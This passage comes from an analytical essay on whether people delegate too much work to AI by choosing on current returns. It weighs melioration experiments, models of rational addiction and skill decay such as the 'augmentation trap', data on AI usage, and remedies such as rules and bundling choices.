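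Complete delegation is therefore worse than no delegation in this model, as it is in the main example. The best policy in the main example is a mixture, but here it is no delegation, because in the long run a learner who never delegates makes no errors and no mixture can improve on that. The model counts only the quality of the work, so it leaves out the day that the analyst saves by delegating, which is most of the reason the AI was attractive to her.

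### How much depends on the details

Huang and Vishnoi change the assumptions in eight ways and find two basins with a boundary between them each time. But the evidence for this ranges from an exact derivation to simulation alone.

| Change to the model | Effect | Support |
|---|---|---|
| AI quality varies from task to task | Same as a constant AI with the same average error | Exact derivation |
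| The learner misjudges the AI | Overrating it enlarges the basin of complete delegation | Mathematical analysis |
| Large errors count for more or less | Basins change size | Analysis and simulation |
| Random noise in how delegation adjusts | Boundary stays sharp under moderate noise | Simulation |
| Two skills that fade at different speeds | Boundary becomes a surface | Simulation |
| The learner picks up something from the AI's work | Skill under complete delegation stays above zero | Analysis and simulation |
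| The AI improves over time | The boundary moves and can overtake a learner | Approximate analysis and simulation |
| Delegated work depends on the learner's skill | Boundary rises for weak learners and can fall for strong ones | Simulation |

Because errors are squared, rare failures count heavily. An AI that does perfect work on 96% of tasks and worthless work on the rest is equivalent to one with a constant skill of 0.8. If people judge it by its usual performance, they will overrate it and delegate too much.

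Learning from the AI's output makes the bad outcome less severe. If this learning pulls the learner's skill towards the AI's as strongly as disuse pulls it towards zero, she ends with half the AI's skill. But it also pulls a learner who is better than the AI down towards the AI's level.

The version in which delegated work also depends on the learner's skill is closest to the analyst's case. When the learner's skill and the AI's count equally and the AI's skill is 0.5, complete delegation ends with an error of 0.56 instead of 0.25, because the learner has no skill left to contribute. Never delegating remains the best long-run policy, since a learner without AI still becomes perfect.

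In the version where the AI improves, delegation is more attractive, but the paper's warning about performance is weaker. The AI's shortfall from perfection eventually shrinks exponentially, while the unaided learner's shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. The AI must therefore overtake even a learner who never delegates, so one who delegates everything ends up doing better work. The proof of a lasting loss requires the AI to stop improving below the level a person can reach. Few kinds of work now look likely to meet that condition for long.

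Huang and Vishnoi present the model as qualitative. It shows which outcomes are possible and what moves the boundary, but not how many months a real person has or where her threshold lies. They explain how to estimate the model's settings from records of repeated tasks, but they apply the method only to invented data. They also name results that would count against the model, such as finding that the side of the boundary on which people start does not predict how well they later work alone. Testing this would require assigning unaided tasks at random, because people who delegate choose which tasks to keep, which makes the work they still do themselves a poor guide to their skill.

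## Whether people choose by current returns

The worked examples assume that the analyst meliorates, or nearly does. The most direct evidence that people choose this way comes from money games that Herrnstein and his colleagues reported in 1986 and 1993.

### Games in which one option is always ahead

In the 1986 experiment, which Herrnstein and colleagues recount in their later paper, 17 people played the ten-minute game described earlier. Using the quicker of two keys lengthened later waits on both. Each press earned two cents, and the waits depended on the player's last ten choices. The experimenters told players only that it paid to make as many choices as possible.

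The best policy was to press the slower key every time, though switching to the quicker key at the very end would have brought a negligible gain. None of the 17 people followed this policy. All but one pressed the quicker key more often than the slower one, and over 40% pressed it at least 90% of the time. Pressing the quicker key every time would have earned 67% of the maximum.

The 1993 games used a picture of a "money machine" that dropped a coin from one of two hoppers. In the conditions closest to the 1986 experiment, one hopper was always better than the other by the same amount, but using it made both worse. The better hopper dropped its one-cent coin two seconds sooner in one version and dropped a coin worth 0.3 cents more in another. In both versions, a person who always used the better hopper would earn two thirds of what she could have earned by never using it.

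Herrnstein and colleagues scored each player with a melioration index:

index = 1 − |m − c| / |m − b|

Here c is the share of choices the player gave to one of the hoppers, m is the share melioration predicts for it, and b is the share that earns the most. As before, an index of 1 means perfect melioration and 0 means the best policy. With parallel lines, m is 1 and b is 0 for the leading hopper, so the index is the share of choices that went to it. Choosing by coin toss would give an index of about 0.5.

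| Condition (all with parallel lines) | People | Melioration index |
|---|---|---|
| Leading option pays sooner, window of 10 | 24 | 0.78 |
| Leading option pays more, window of 10 | 20 | 0.31 |
| Pays sooner, window of 10, new players | 32 | 0.85 |
| Pays sooner, window of 3 | 32 | 0.46 |
| Pays sooner, no hint | 12 | 0.86 |
| Pays sooner, medium hint | 12 | 0.73 |
| Pays sooner, strong hint | 12 | 0.40 |

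Three separate groups that played for shorter delays without a hint scored 0.78, 0.85 and 0.86, so the tendency is repeatable. With a window of only three choices, players scored about the same as if they had chosen at random. When the leading option paid in larger coins, they chose it less than a third of the time.

Herrnstein and colleagues suggest that coin values were easier to handle because they appeared on the screen as numbers, whereas players had to estimate the delays. Players also felt a delay at once but could spend the money only after the session. Much of what the analyst gains by delegating is time, so her choice may be closer to the delay version, in which people did badly.

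Impatience explains only a little of the result. The 64 people in the third and fourth rows of the table also played a version in which every falling coin cost them a cent. The best policy in that version was to take the quicker coin every time, because this slowed the coins down overall, so impatience would have helped. People came only slightly closer to the best policy than in the version where they earned money, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

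Not knowing about the later effect explains more. The medium hint said that repeated choices might change the speed of both options, and the strong hint said which option sped them up and which slowed them down. The more the hint revealed, the less people meliorated. Even so, only three of the 12 people with the strong hint came close to the best policy, and two still meliorated. Those with the medium hint moved away from the best policy as they played, choosing the quicker option 58% of the time in the first two thirds of the session and 73% in the last third.

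The experimenters also asked the players in the hint experiment how they had chosen. Those whose choices were closest to pure melioration often said they had tried to pick the shorter delay each time. That is the comparison the theory describes, so their replies support the theory more directly than the choices alone do. None of the players without a hint stated anything like the best rule.

### How well the games match the analyst's choice

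In all of these conditions, the best policy was to use only the option that was worse at the moment. In the main example, the AI is always better at the moment, but the analyst does best by delegating a third of her reports. None of the 1993 games had both an option that was always better at the moment and a best policy of mixing the two options.

The difference matters if people give later effects some weight. In the delay game with a window of ten, taking the quicker coin saves two seconds now but adds 0.4 seconds to each of the next ten waits, or four seconds in all. A person should take the quicker coin every time if they count less than half of those four seconds, and never if they count more than half. A score near 1 therefore shows only that someone counts less than half of the internality.

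Complete delegation in the main example requires more than that, since the analyst has to count a fifth or less of the internality. If she counted 30%, she would take the quicker coin every time in the laboratory but would still write about one report in eight herself. The games better match the example in which delegating damages an understanding that both kinds of report need. In that example, as in the delay game, the internality changes nothing unless she counts more than half of it.

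In other games in the 1993 paper, the best policy was a mixture and melioration predicted a mixture too, so the results were less clear. The 64 people who played the game modelled on overwork scored 0.24 on average, much closer to the best policy than to melioration. In two later games with crossing curves, players divided their choices about evenly, so they scored 0.53 when pay differed in delay and 0.51 when it differed in coin value.

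In those two games, an even division lies about midway between the melioration point and the best policy, so partial foresight and guessing would produce similar scores. Herrnstein and colleagues note that the two options return nearly the same near a matching point, which makes it hard to tell which is ahead. There is therefore little support for the prediction that a person will settle at a matching point, such as delegating two thirds of her reports. There is much better support for the prediction that she will drift to one extreme when one option stays clearly ahead, at least when the reward is time.

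### Whether people learn to do better

Tunney and Shanks (2002), in *A re‐examination of melioration and rational choice*, challenged the view that people naturally meliorate. In their four experiments, one option again paid more on each choice and the other paid more overall. People mostly chose the option that paid more overall when the payoffs differed in size. They meliorated when the payoffs differed in probability, but could overcome this after practising without rewards. According to Neth, Sims and Gray (2006), in *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, the bias also weakened when the payoffs were losses.

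Stillwell and Tunney (2012), in *Individuals’ insight into intrapersonal externalities*, emphasize feedback more. They say people in the 2002 experiments overcame their poor choices if they regularly learned how their results compared with the best possible and had about 1,000 choices to learn from. They conclude that melioration in these games is a failure to learn the payoffs fully, not a stable bias.

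Neth and colleagues also tested feedback, with less encouraging results. Thirty students each made 800 choices. Each choice could win two cents, with a probability that depended on the student's last ten choices. After every ten choices, two of the three groups saw how much they could expect to win by continuing as before and how much by switching to the best policy. One group saw these forecasts for the next 20 choices and the other for the rest of the session.

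| Feedback | Share of choices given to the better long-run option | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | $7.27 |
| Forecast for the next 20 choices | 46% | $7.81 |
| Forecast for the rest of the session | 55% | $8.18 |

The group averages rose in the expected order, but people within each group varied so much that chance could explain the differences between groups. At least half of each group still chose by current returns. The few who found the best policy rarely abandoned it, and three people in the group with the longest forecast found it within the first 80 choices.

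In Stillwell and Tunney's first experiment, the later harm was easier to see. Forty-nine people chose between a button worth 5 points and one worth 10. Each choice also used up part of a budget of 150 "game units", and pressing the 10-point button raised the number of units that later choices would use, from one to as many as three. Always pressing the 5-point button would earn 750 points before the budget ran out, compared with 530 for always pressing the 10-point button. After each choice, the screen showed the points gained and the units lost in separate boxes.

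Over eight sessions, people moved steadily towards the 5-point button. They also increasingly switched to the 10-point button when the budget was nearly gone and the later cost no longer mattered, as a maximizer would. People whose pay depended on their points did no better than people who received a fixed sum, which suggests that people at first lacked understanding, not motivation. The best players only needed to see that one button usually raised the cost and the other usually lowered it, not exactly how past choices produced it.

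The analyst has no such display. She makes one choice a week instead of hundreds in an hour, and the loss is mixed in with everything else that makes a report better or worse. She does have one advantage over the players, because most people know that skills fade without practice. The players began with no idea how their game worked, so the results may overstate how often people overlook a loss of skill.

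### Whether melioration is a mistake

Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as Rational Choice*, argue that people who meliorate may be making good use of the evidence they have. They had 12 students make 800 choices each under the same payoff rules as in the feedback experiment. One option always had a chance of reward 33 percentage points higher than the other, but a student who chose only that option would win a third of the time, compared with two thirds for a student who chose only the other. Seven students favoured the option with the higher current chance of reward, three favoured the other, and two showed no clear preference. The students earned $7.72 on average, compared with about $10.67 for the best policy and $5.33 for pure melioration. Even the strongest meliorator sometimes chose the other option.

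Sims and colleagues calculated what an ideal learner would have concluded from the same experience. This learner aims for the highest long-run earnings and starts with no bias towards the true rule. It has to infer how many past choices matter, which sequences of choices amount to the same situation, and how likely a reward is in each situation. After 400 choices, about half of the students had seen evidence that would have led this learner to expect the most from pure melioration and the least from the policy that was actually best. Students whose evidence supported the best policy more strongly also chose it more often afterwards.

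The students' choices had partly determined the evidence they saw, so Sims and colleagues also let the model make its own choices. It too came to favour the option that paid more at the moment. In a further simulation, the model chose at random and needed more than 20,000 choices, about 24 hours in the laboratory, to learn that the other option paid more overall. Choosing that option three times in four did not help, because the tempting option nearly always won on the rare occasions when the model tried it.

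The model learns slowly partly because it allows for so many possible rules. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that a person with the right hunch could learn faster, and three of their students did find the better option. But the model still needed several thousand choices when it was limited from the start to rules in which only the number of recent choices of each kind mattered.

The argument is weaker for the 1993 delay games. Rewards in the students' game came at random, so a run of luck could hide the pattern. The delays in the 1993 games were exact, so a player could have measured the difference in a couple of minutes by taking one option a dozen times in a row and then the other. Hardly anyone discovered it, so something other than noisy evidence must have stopped the rest.

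The argument changes the explanation of the analyst's behavior more than the prediction. If her weekly results give her no reason to suspect a loss, she will delegate everything, as a pure meliorator would. But if she merely lacked evidence, she would change course on learning about the loss, while a pure meliorator would not. The hint experiment suggests that both kinds of people exist, since the strong hint moved most players part of the way but left two of the 12 where they were.

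### Whether people delegate to AI in this way

Records of AI use show what people delegated but not what they compared beforehand, so they are only indirect evidence about melioration. Surveys and tests give some idea of whether people would notice their own work getting worse. In the month-long news study, people's confidence could rise without any gain in their unaided skill, which suggests that some would not notice.

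The June report of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions (Anthropic, 2026). Those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their pay, their job security and the meaning of their work, and they felt their skills were growing in value. People on a primrose path might well answer this way, but so might people who have handed over only work they no longer need to practise. Skills can also become more valuable to employers while a person's unaided work gets worse, so the answers do not show whether these users had lost anything. The sample excluded infrequent users, and about 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American workers.

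Free Press Journal's *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains, Learning Benefits* (2026) mentions that some users worry about losing skills, although most reported gains in learning. In the main example, however, a little worry would make no difference.

The evidence on whether people increasingly hand over whole tasks is mixed. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic found that collaborative use, in which people learn, revise a piece of work or ask for feedback, had grown to just over half of conversations on its chat service. Most of the traffic that reached Claude through other companies' software was still automated. The June report, the newest in the series, describes a shift in the kind of product people use. Most use of Claude was conversation a year earlier, but long tasks carried out by an agent now make up a growing share.

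People leave more to Claude in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than in the company's chat and Cowork products. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and the rating was higher in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The average gap was 0.37 points. About a third of the gap arose because people used the products for different things, and the rest because they delegated more when doing the same tasks. For example, half of the chat and Cowork conversations that produced a blog post or article took 13 or more exchanges, while the typical Claude Code session that produced one had one human prompt.

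Anthropic compared different sessions, not the same people before and after they switched tools, so the users of Claude Code may already have been more willing to delegate. Part of the gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that ran on the same model, so better models do not fully explain it. If the product itself makes the difference, a person can move towards complete delegation by changing tools once, without comparing her own work with the AI's each time.

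People do not always do less when the AI does more. In chat and Cowork conversations, Claude produced 1.34 times as much text per turn on tasks from better-paid occupations as on tasks from the worst-paid ones, but people also took 1.53 times as many turns, so they stayed involved where the work was probably worth the most.

Anthropic's staff are an extreme case. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded partly by building tools to monitor the agents. Someone who cannot read most of the work she delegates has only a rough idea of its value, so even comparing current returns, as melioration requires, becomes difficult.

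A rising share of whole-task delegation would not by itself show that people meliorate. A person who looked far ahead would also delegate more as the AI improved, and would delegate everything if that was the best outcome. New users who delegate heavily could raise the average even if no one changed their habits. Firms also reorganize work deliberately. In interviews at 58 companies for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people said the most valuable uses of AI often involved redesigning roles and workplaces around it. A manager who redesigns a role chooses a policy for many tasks at once, unlike the analyst, who decides each week.

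A better test would compare two tasks on which the AI has the same lead today, but choose them so that delegating the second does more harm to a person's later work. A pure meliorator would delegate both equally often, while someone who considered the later harm would do more of the second task herself, provided she knew about the harm. Researchers would therefore have to tell some participants about it and leave others to find out, as Herrnstein and colleagues did with their hints.

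## Complete delegation by people and firms that look ahead

The records of an analyst who delegates every report would look the same whether she was a meliorator or had foreseen the loss and accepted it. She might accept it because the first delegated reports are worth far more than her own, the decline comes later, and she cares more about this year than about later years.

### A user who plans ahead

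Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, apply this idea to drugs, drink and cigarettes. In their model, a user makes one consistent plan for her whole life. Each use of a good adds to a stock of past use, called consumption capital, which shrinks at a constant rate. A large stock of a harmful good lowers her well-being and perhaps her earnings. She therefore counts the full price of each unit as the market price plus the discounted value of the later harm, and uses the good only while it is worth that much to her. Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for a person if using more of it now leads her to use more later. This can happen only if past use makes present use more attractive. If that effect is strong enough, a period of stress can leave even a consistent planner with a lasting habit.

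In the main example, delegation is harmful but not addictive in this sense, because the AI's lead shrinks as the analyst delegates more. Delegation can be addictive when her own reports lose value faster than delegated ones. In either case, a planner can end up delegating everything.

### How much of the loss a planner counts

Take the main example with gradual skill change, in which K, the running average of past delegation, moves towards the present share p at the rate δ. Let r be the analyst's discount rate, so that a report t months away counts e^(−rt) times as much as one today. An extra handover raises K, and the effect then fades. Its effects on all later reports add up to one full internality, spread over time in proportion to δe^(−δt). After discounting, the fraction she counts is

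∫ δe^(−δt) × e^(−rt) dt = δ / (δ + r)

Once she has settled at a share p, so that K equals p, a further handover stops paying when

v_A − v_S = δ/(δ + r) × [(1 − p) × 20 + p × 50]

This is the condition for an analyst with partial foresight and μ = δ/(δ + r). She delegates everything if μ is at most 1/5, which means r is at least 4δ.

In the long run, a planner who knows both value curves and makes no errors thus behaves like a partial meliorator. The gain from a handover comes today and the loss comes later, so she counts only part of the loss. The more slowly her skill fades, the later the loss comes and the less of it she counts. If r is greater than δ, she counts less than half of the loss, delegates more than two thirds of her reports and averages less than the 60 she had before the AI. This is still her best plan, because the early gains are worth more to her than the later losses.

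Becker and Murphy find that faster fading reduces the future harm from using a harmful good, which seems to contradict this. In their model, each use adds the same amount to the stock of past use, so faster fading only shortens the harm. In the analyst's case, a skill that recovers faster also declines faster, so the same total loss happens sooner.

The next table applies the result to an analyst who discounts at 10% a year. The last column is for an analyst who does not discount but has a constant chance of leaving the job each month.

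| Half-life of skill | Weight on the internality | Share she settles at | She first delegates everything for | Permanent complete delegation is best if she expects to stay less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.93 | 0.37 | 4 months | 2.2 months |
| 2 years | 0.78 | 0.46 | 21 months | 8.7 months |
| 10 years | 0.41 | 0.75 | 20 years | 3.6 years |

The fourth column follows from how her skill changes. A planner in full practice has more skill than she intends to keep, so she does best to delegate every report until K falls to her target, and then start writing again. With a two-year half-life, she would write nothing for almost two years.

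The last column relies on Becker and Murphy's observation that, for someone who does not discount the future, the inverse of the years she has left to live works roughly like a discount rate. The inverse of the time an analyst expects to stay in her job works the same way, as long as the skill is worthless to her afterwards. If she knew her last day and her skill had a half-life of six months, she would delegate everything for about the last eight months, even if she did not discount the future.

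Complete delegation therefore isn't enough to show that someone has made a mistake. The analyst may not intend to keep her skill, or she may be about to leave. The AI may also be good enough that complete delegation is best for everyone. But if skill has a six-month half-life, impatience would lead her to delegate everything for good only if r exceeded 500% a year. An observer who had measured the two curves and how fast skill fades, and who knew the analyst meant to stay for years, could reasonably conclude that she was not counting most of the loss.

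### How to tell a planner from a meliorator

Three kinds of people might neglect the later loss. An ignorant analyst does not know that delegated reports will get worse, and she changes her behavior when she finds out. An impatient analyst knows this, but she discounts later reports at a constant rate and keeps to her plan. An inconsistently impatient analyst gives extra weight to this week's report, which economists call present bias. Suppose she values any later report half as much as this week's, on top of ordinary discounting. When she plans for next month, she counts 0.93 of the internality, but when next month arrives she counts only half that and delegates more than she had planned. *Cigarette Taxes and Smoking Participation* distinguishes naive people, who overestimate their future self-control, from sophisticated people, who foresee the problem. A meliorator can resemble any of the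 three kinds, because melioration describes the comparison she makes, not her reason for making it.

Regret is the most obvious sign of a mistake, but it is hard to interpret. A planner may be sorry that her reports have got worse and still make the same choices again with the same information. Becker and Murphy's addicts can be unhappy too, because people often start after a divorce or the loss of a job, but they would be unhappier without the addictive good. It would be more useful to ask the analyst, before she starts, what a delegated report will be worth after a year of complete delegation. With a six-month half-life, the answer is 62.5. If she says 100, she is choosing without knowing about the loss. If she answers correctly, she may still not take the loss into account when she chooses.

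A consistent planner has no reason to ask for a rule that limits her use of AI, since she can limit it herself. *Cigarette Taxes and Smoking Participation* points out that a higher tax necessarily makes the smoker worse off in Becker and Murphy's model. An analyst who asks her manager to block the AI every third week is therefore probably not a consistent planner. Not asking is weaker evidence that she is one, because an ignorant or naive person wouldn't ask either.

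People who care about the future should change their behaviour when they learn something new about it. Becker and Murphy cite the response to the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. Eleven years later, by one estimate, cigarette consumption per person was 34% lower than it would otherwise have been, and smoking among men aged 21 to 24 also fell by more than a third. Becker and Murphy take this as strong evidence against the view that most smokers are myopic. It does show that many smokers gave some weight to the future harm, but not that they gave it full weight. Participants in Herrnstein and colleagues' hint experiment likewise responded to the truth, but most did so only partly.

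Announced changes distinguish the accounts more clearly. Suppose the firm tells the analyst that it will withdraw the AI in a year. A meliorator behaves as before until the AI is gone, because the announcement does not change how her options compare this week. A planner changes her behaviour earlier, though how early and in which direction depends on the curves and on how fast her skill fades. If practice matters more for her own reports than for delegated ones, she practises more in advance. In the main example, practice matters more for delegated reports, so it will be worth less after the withdrawal, and she delegates more in the last months before it.

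Becker and Murphy likewise treat the response to expected price rises as a major way to distinguish planners from myopic users. Economists often test for foresight indirectly, using a method described in *Are smokers rational addicts?* that relates a person's smoking in one period to her smoking in the periods before and after. If future smoking helps to explain present smoking, they count this as evidence of foresight. *Cigarette Smoking in Indonesia* found a strong link with past smoking but only a weak one with future smoking, which it could not distinguish from zero, and it rejected the rational model in favour of the myopic one. Neither outcome is conclusive, because a weak link may still be real, and any lasting cause of smoking, such as a stressful job, can produce a link without foresight.

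A person's willingness to accept worse results for a while also shows that she plans ahead. In the example with a tipping point, an analyst who has delegated everything for years can write a report worth 20 or delegate one worth 50. A meliorator never goes back to writing her own, but a planner does whenever r is smaller than δ, because her own reports will eventually be worth 80.

### The augmentation trap

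Caosun and Aral give the most detailed account of AI use by a decision-maker who foresees the loss of skill. With s for the worker's present skill, S for her full potential and p for how intensively she uses AI, output at any moment is

(1 − p)s + p(α + βs − γp)

and skill changes at the rate

ds/dt = δ × [S(1 − p) − s]

The decision-maker chooses p at every moment to maximize discounted output. The model assumes a single skill, a fixed α and β, and AI use that always reduces practice. It leaves out any new skills people gain from working with AI, and Caosun and Aral accept that such skills could make up for the loss.

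The long-run result depends mainly on α and β. Caosun and Aral divide the possibilities into five regions and illustrate them with examples, but they did not measure which region any job falls in.

| Region | What a planner does in the long run | Output compared with no AI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Does not use AI | The same | Plumbing, complex negotiations |
| II | Uses AI for part of the work | Lower | Entry-level financial analysis with AI drafts |
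| III | Hands over everything | Lower | Customer-service scripts |
| IV | Uses AI for part of the work | Higher | Experienced doctors with diagnostic AI |
| V | Hands over everything | Higher | Data entry, templated letters |

The boundaries are easiest to find when β is 1, so that the AI adds the same amount at every skill level. In the paper's main settings, S is 1, δ is 0.3 a year (a half-life of 2.3 years) and r is 0.1. The weight δ/(δ + r) is then 0.75, and a planner uses the AI only if α exceeds this weight. With γ at 0.15, she uses it for part of the work until α reaches 1.05, and for all of the work above that. Complete delegation produces less than working without AI until α reaches 1.15. If γ is large enough that she always keeps some of the work, she produces less than she would without AI until α reaches 1.25, the figure given earlier.

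When α is 1.1, which lies in Region III, a fully skilled worker who delegates everything raises output from 1 to 1.95 at once. Output then declines, returning to 1 after ten years and eventually settling at 0.95. Delegating a third of the work would give a higher long-run output of 1.017. But a planner who knows all this and discounts output at 10% a year still delegates everything, because total discounted output is 12 with complete delegation, 11 with a third delegated from the start, and 10 without AI.

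The planner delegates completely here with r at only a third of δ, whereas in the main example r must be four times δ. In the main example, the AI's lead at complete delegation is 10, a fifth of the internality. Here the last bit of delegation still gains 0.8 for every 1 it loses later, so a little impatience is enough. It is therefore quite possible for a careful planner to delegate completely when the AI remains far ahead to the end.

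Caosun and Aral call a lower long-run output "steady-state loss" and reserve "augmentation trap" for the worse case in which a worker's total discounted payoff, at her own discount rate, is lower than it would have been without AI. They show that a worker who plans her own AI use never falls into the trap, since she could have chosen not to use AI. The trap arises when someone else decides how much AI she uses. To harm herself by her own standards, she would have to make a mistake such as melioration.

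### When a manager decides and the worker bears the loss

If α is 0.8 and the other settings stay the same, a worker planning for ten years (r = 0.10) would delegate a sixth of her work and be slightly better off. A manager who expects to stay for three years (r = 0.33) counts less than half of the later loss and has her delegate everything. Output rises from 1 to 1.65, stays above 1 for three and a half years and eventually falls to 0.65. Discounted at the manager's rate, this output is worth 17% more than output without AI, but at the worker's rate it is worth 10% less.

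These figures follow from the paper's formulas. Caosun and Aral's own example, with a β of 1.3, is milder. The manager sets AI use at 26%, while the worker would choose 14%, and the worker's skill ends up about 14% lower than it would under her own choice. Caosun and Aral prove that a large enough difference in patience leads to the trap wherever AI use lowers long-run output.

The calculation treats the worker's output as her payoff. An employee on a fixed salary may lose nothing when her output falls, at least until she looks for another job. The paper's second source of conflict does not depend on this assumption. A worker's skill may be valuable to her outside the firm, for instance because other employers would pay for it, and the firm has no reason to count that value. When α is 0.9 and the firm and worker are equally patient, the firm sets AI use at a half. The worker is then worse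 off than without AI if a unit of skill is worth more to her outside the job than a tenth of what it produces in the job. Caosun and Aral expect engineers in a city with many employers to resist losing their skills more than engineers in a company town, who have little use for those skills elsewhere.

The April 2026 version of Caosun and Aral's paper, which they have since revised, also concludes that AI can divide workers permanently when β is below 1. In its example, with a full potential of 5, workers who start with a skill below 1.67 lose all of it, and the others reach their full potential. But 1.67 is the threshold for someone who ignores later skill. At the paper's discount rate of 10%, a worker with no skill would produce a discounted total of 25 by never using the AI and 15 by handing it everything, so a planner would not hand over everything. Over a manager's three-year horizon,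 the totals are 3.5 and 4.5, so handing over everything is better than never using the AI. The result in the example therefore requires either melioration or a short horizon.

Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, use illustrative numbers to compare following immediate rewards with following the best long-run plan, for a worker who can have high or low skill. On a task that offers training, a low-skilled worker earns 15 by delegating and 10 by doing it herself, but she has a 30% chance of becoming highly skilled if she does it herself and no chance if she delegates. High skill matters on novel tasks, where her own work earns 100 and the AI's earns 1. A worker who considers only immediate rewards never practises while her skill is low. Even if she starts with high skill, she eventually loses it and then delegates everything permanently. A worker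 who plans ahead, valuing each period at 90% of the one before, does the training tasks herself and delegates the repetitive ones.

*The Capability Transfer* extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff, run by a manager with a three-year horizon. In its baseline simulation, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it first has too few senior people for its work. The loss reaches 1.5% of tasks by 2035 and 9% by 2050. A manager who adopted AI in 2026 and left three years later would see none of this loss. The dates depend on how fast AI systems absorb what experienced staff know, and nobody has measured that rate.

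### Lower output without a mistake about skill

Workers can also delegate more than their firm would like. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* shows that this can happen without anyone losing skill. Suppose a finished task is worth 1 to the worker, and doing all of it takes effort that she values at 0.3. The AI either completes the task or fails entirely, and she must decide how much to do before she knows which. If the AI works 70% of the time or less, she does the whole task herself and output is 1. If it works 75% of the time, she does nothing and output averages 0.75. Her payoff rises from 0.7 to 0.75 because she saves the effort. The more reliable AI has led her to delegate completely and cut output by a quarter, even though she chose correctly for herself. If she could check the AI's work before deciding how much to do, she would do the task only when the AI had failed, and output would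 be 1.

The paper's other main result, in which a better AI weakens skill and lowers long-run productivity, initially assumes that workers consider only their present payoff, which effectively makes them meliorators. The paper reports that the decline can also occur when workers look ahead. Its productivity measure leaves out the effort workers save, but it finds similar results for a measure that includes effort.

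In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the loss of shared knowledge is a side effect that falls mostly on other people, so it can happen without melioration. They find that better ways of sharing what people learn always raise welfare and make a collapse of knowledge less likely.

*Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) finds a long-run loss without any such side effect. When firms automate junior tasks, people in careers that need experience earn more of their income late in life. This makes those careers less attractive to enter, so fewer people do, and the supply of experienced workers shrinks. If automation saves little money, long-run output falls. Yet the transition is Pareto efficient, meaning no policy could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off.

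| Model | Does it need melioration? | What ends up lower |
|---|---|---|
| The main example, with ordinary discount rates and a skill that fades within months | Yes | The analyst's own long-run average |
| Huang and Vishnoi | It assumes melioration | The learner's own long-run performance |
| Caosun and Aral, worker decides | No | Long-run output, but not her discounted payoff |
| Caosun and Aral, manager decides | No | The worker's discounted payoff |
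| *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, fading skill | It assumes present-minded workers, but foresight does not remove the result | Long-run productivity |
| *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, unreliable AI | No | Output, but not the worker's payoff |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | No | Knowledge that other people rely on |
| Asriyan and colleagues | No | Long-run output |

A warning about lost skill could stop an analyst who had overlooked the loss. It would not change the decision of the manager in Caosun and Aral's model, who has already taken the loss into account and would still have the worker delegate everything.

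## What leads to a mixed allocation instead

A warning changes only what a person knows, while other remedies change what she compares, what each choice brings her, or how much her work suffers from lack of practice. In the main example, an analyst who always chooses the option with the higher current return ends up with 50 points per report, while delegating one report in three would give her 63.3. A perfect remedy would gain her 13.3 points per report.

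### Choosing a share instead of a report

The analyst could decide once a year how many reports to delegate, instead of deciding each week. She would then compare long-run averages, so she could still pick the highest number and make the right choice.

Heyman (1996), in *Resolving the contradictions of addiction*, describes this as a change in frame of reference. A person using a local frame weighs this drink against no drink, which favours excess. If she uses a global frame, she compares patterns of drinking, which favours controlled use. Heyman cites an experiment he ran with Tanz as evidence that the frame can shift towards good choices or bad ones. He explains relapse as a return from the global frame to the local one.

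*How do people choose between local and global bookkeeping?* (1996), a commentary on Heyman's article, discusses why people who have learned to keep overall accounts so often go back to local ones. If knowing that 63.3 is more than 50 were enough, the analyst would never relapse. The commentary's explanation is that a person has to bargain with her future self, because a rule made for the whole year has to be kept even in the weeks when breaking it looks better.

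The main example shows how weak a rule can be. Suppose the analyst's rule is to delegate every third report, and this week she is due to write the report herself. Delegating it anyway gains her 30 but reduces what she gets from the next 20 reports by a total of 30, because at the best share the gain from one more handover equals the internality. Even a perfect maximizer would therefore lose nothing by making a single exception, and anyone who discounts the future at all would gain from it. But if she makes an exception every time, she ends up with 50.

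Ainslie (2010), in *The Core Process in Addictions and Other Impulses*, proposes that people keep to a resolution by treating the present choice as a test case for a bundle of similar future choices. If they break the rule today, they also lose the expectation that they will keep it later.

According to *Cardinal Anomalies* (2015), bundling helps people who discount hyperbolically, meaning that a reward loses value quickly over the first short delay and slowly after that. Distant rewards therefore keep a relatively high weight and add up over a long series. Bundling gives no such help to people who discount at a constant rate.

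Suppose a report t weeks away counts 1/(1 + t/10) as much as today's, so one ten weeks away counts half. The later losses from a single exception still total 30, but today they count as only 16. That is less than the immediate gain of 30, so she delegates. If she believes this week's choice will settle how she works for more than a year, keeping the rule is better under the same discounting.

Bundling her choices works only while she believes that one exception leads to the next. In a busy week, she can tell herself that the circumstances are special and set no precedent. A precise rule, such as delegating only every third report, is probably easier to keep than a resolution to delegate "about a third", because "about" always lets her delegate now and promise to write more next month.

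Ainslie argues in *A Selectionist View of the Ego* that keeping rules in this way to stay consistent also leads to compulsive side effects. Someone who fears every exception may keep a rule after the reason for it has gone. If the AI's quality rose from 100 to 140, complete delegation would bring the analyst 90 per report and her old rule only 76.7. By keeping the rule, she would then lose 13.3 per report, the same amount she used to gain from it.

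She could also ask her manager to lock her out of the AI for two weeks in every three. *Cardinal Anomalies* considers such direct commitments of limited use in everyday life. A worker whose manager controls the software may find them easier to arrange than someone trying to drink less would.

### Showing her the loss

Regular tests without AI miss the loss in delegated reports, so it would help to test the analyst's checking too, for instance by planting a few errors in an AI-written report and counting how many she finds. Huang and Vishnoi suggest a similar pairing for estimating their model, in which the person does some randomly chosen tasks alone and the AI does a benchmark set of tasks alone.

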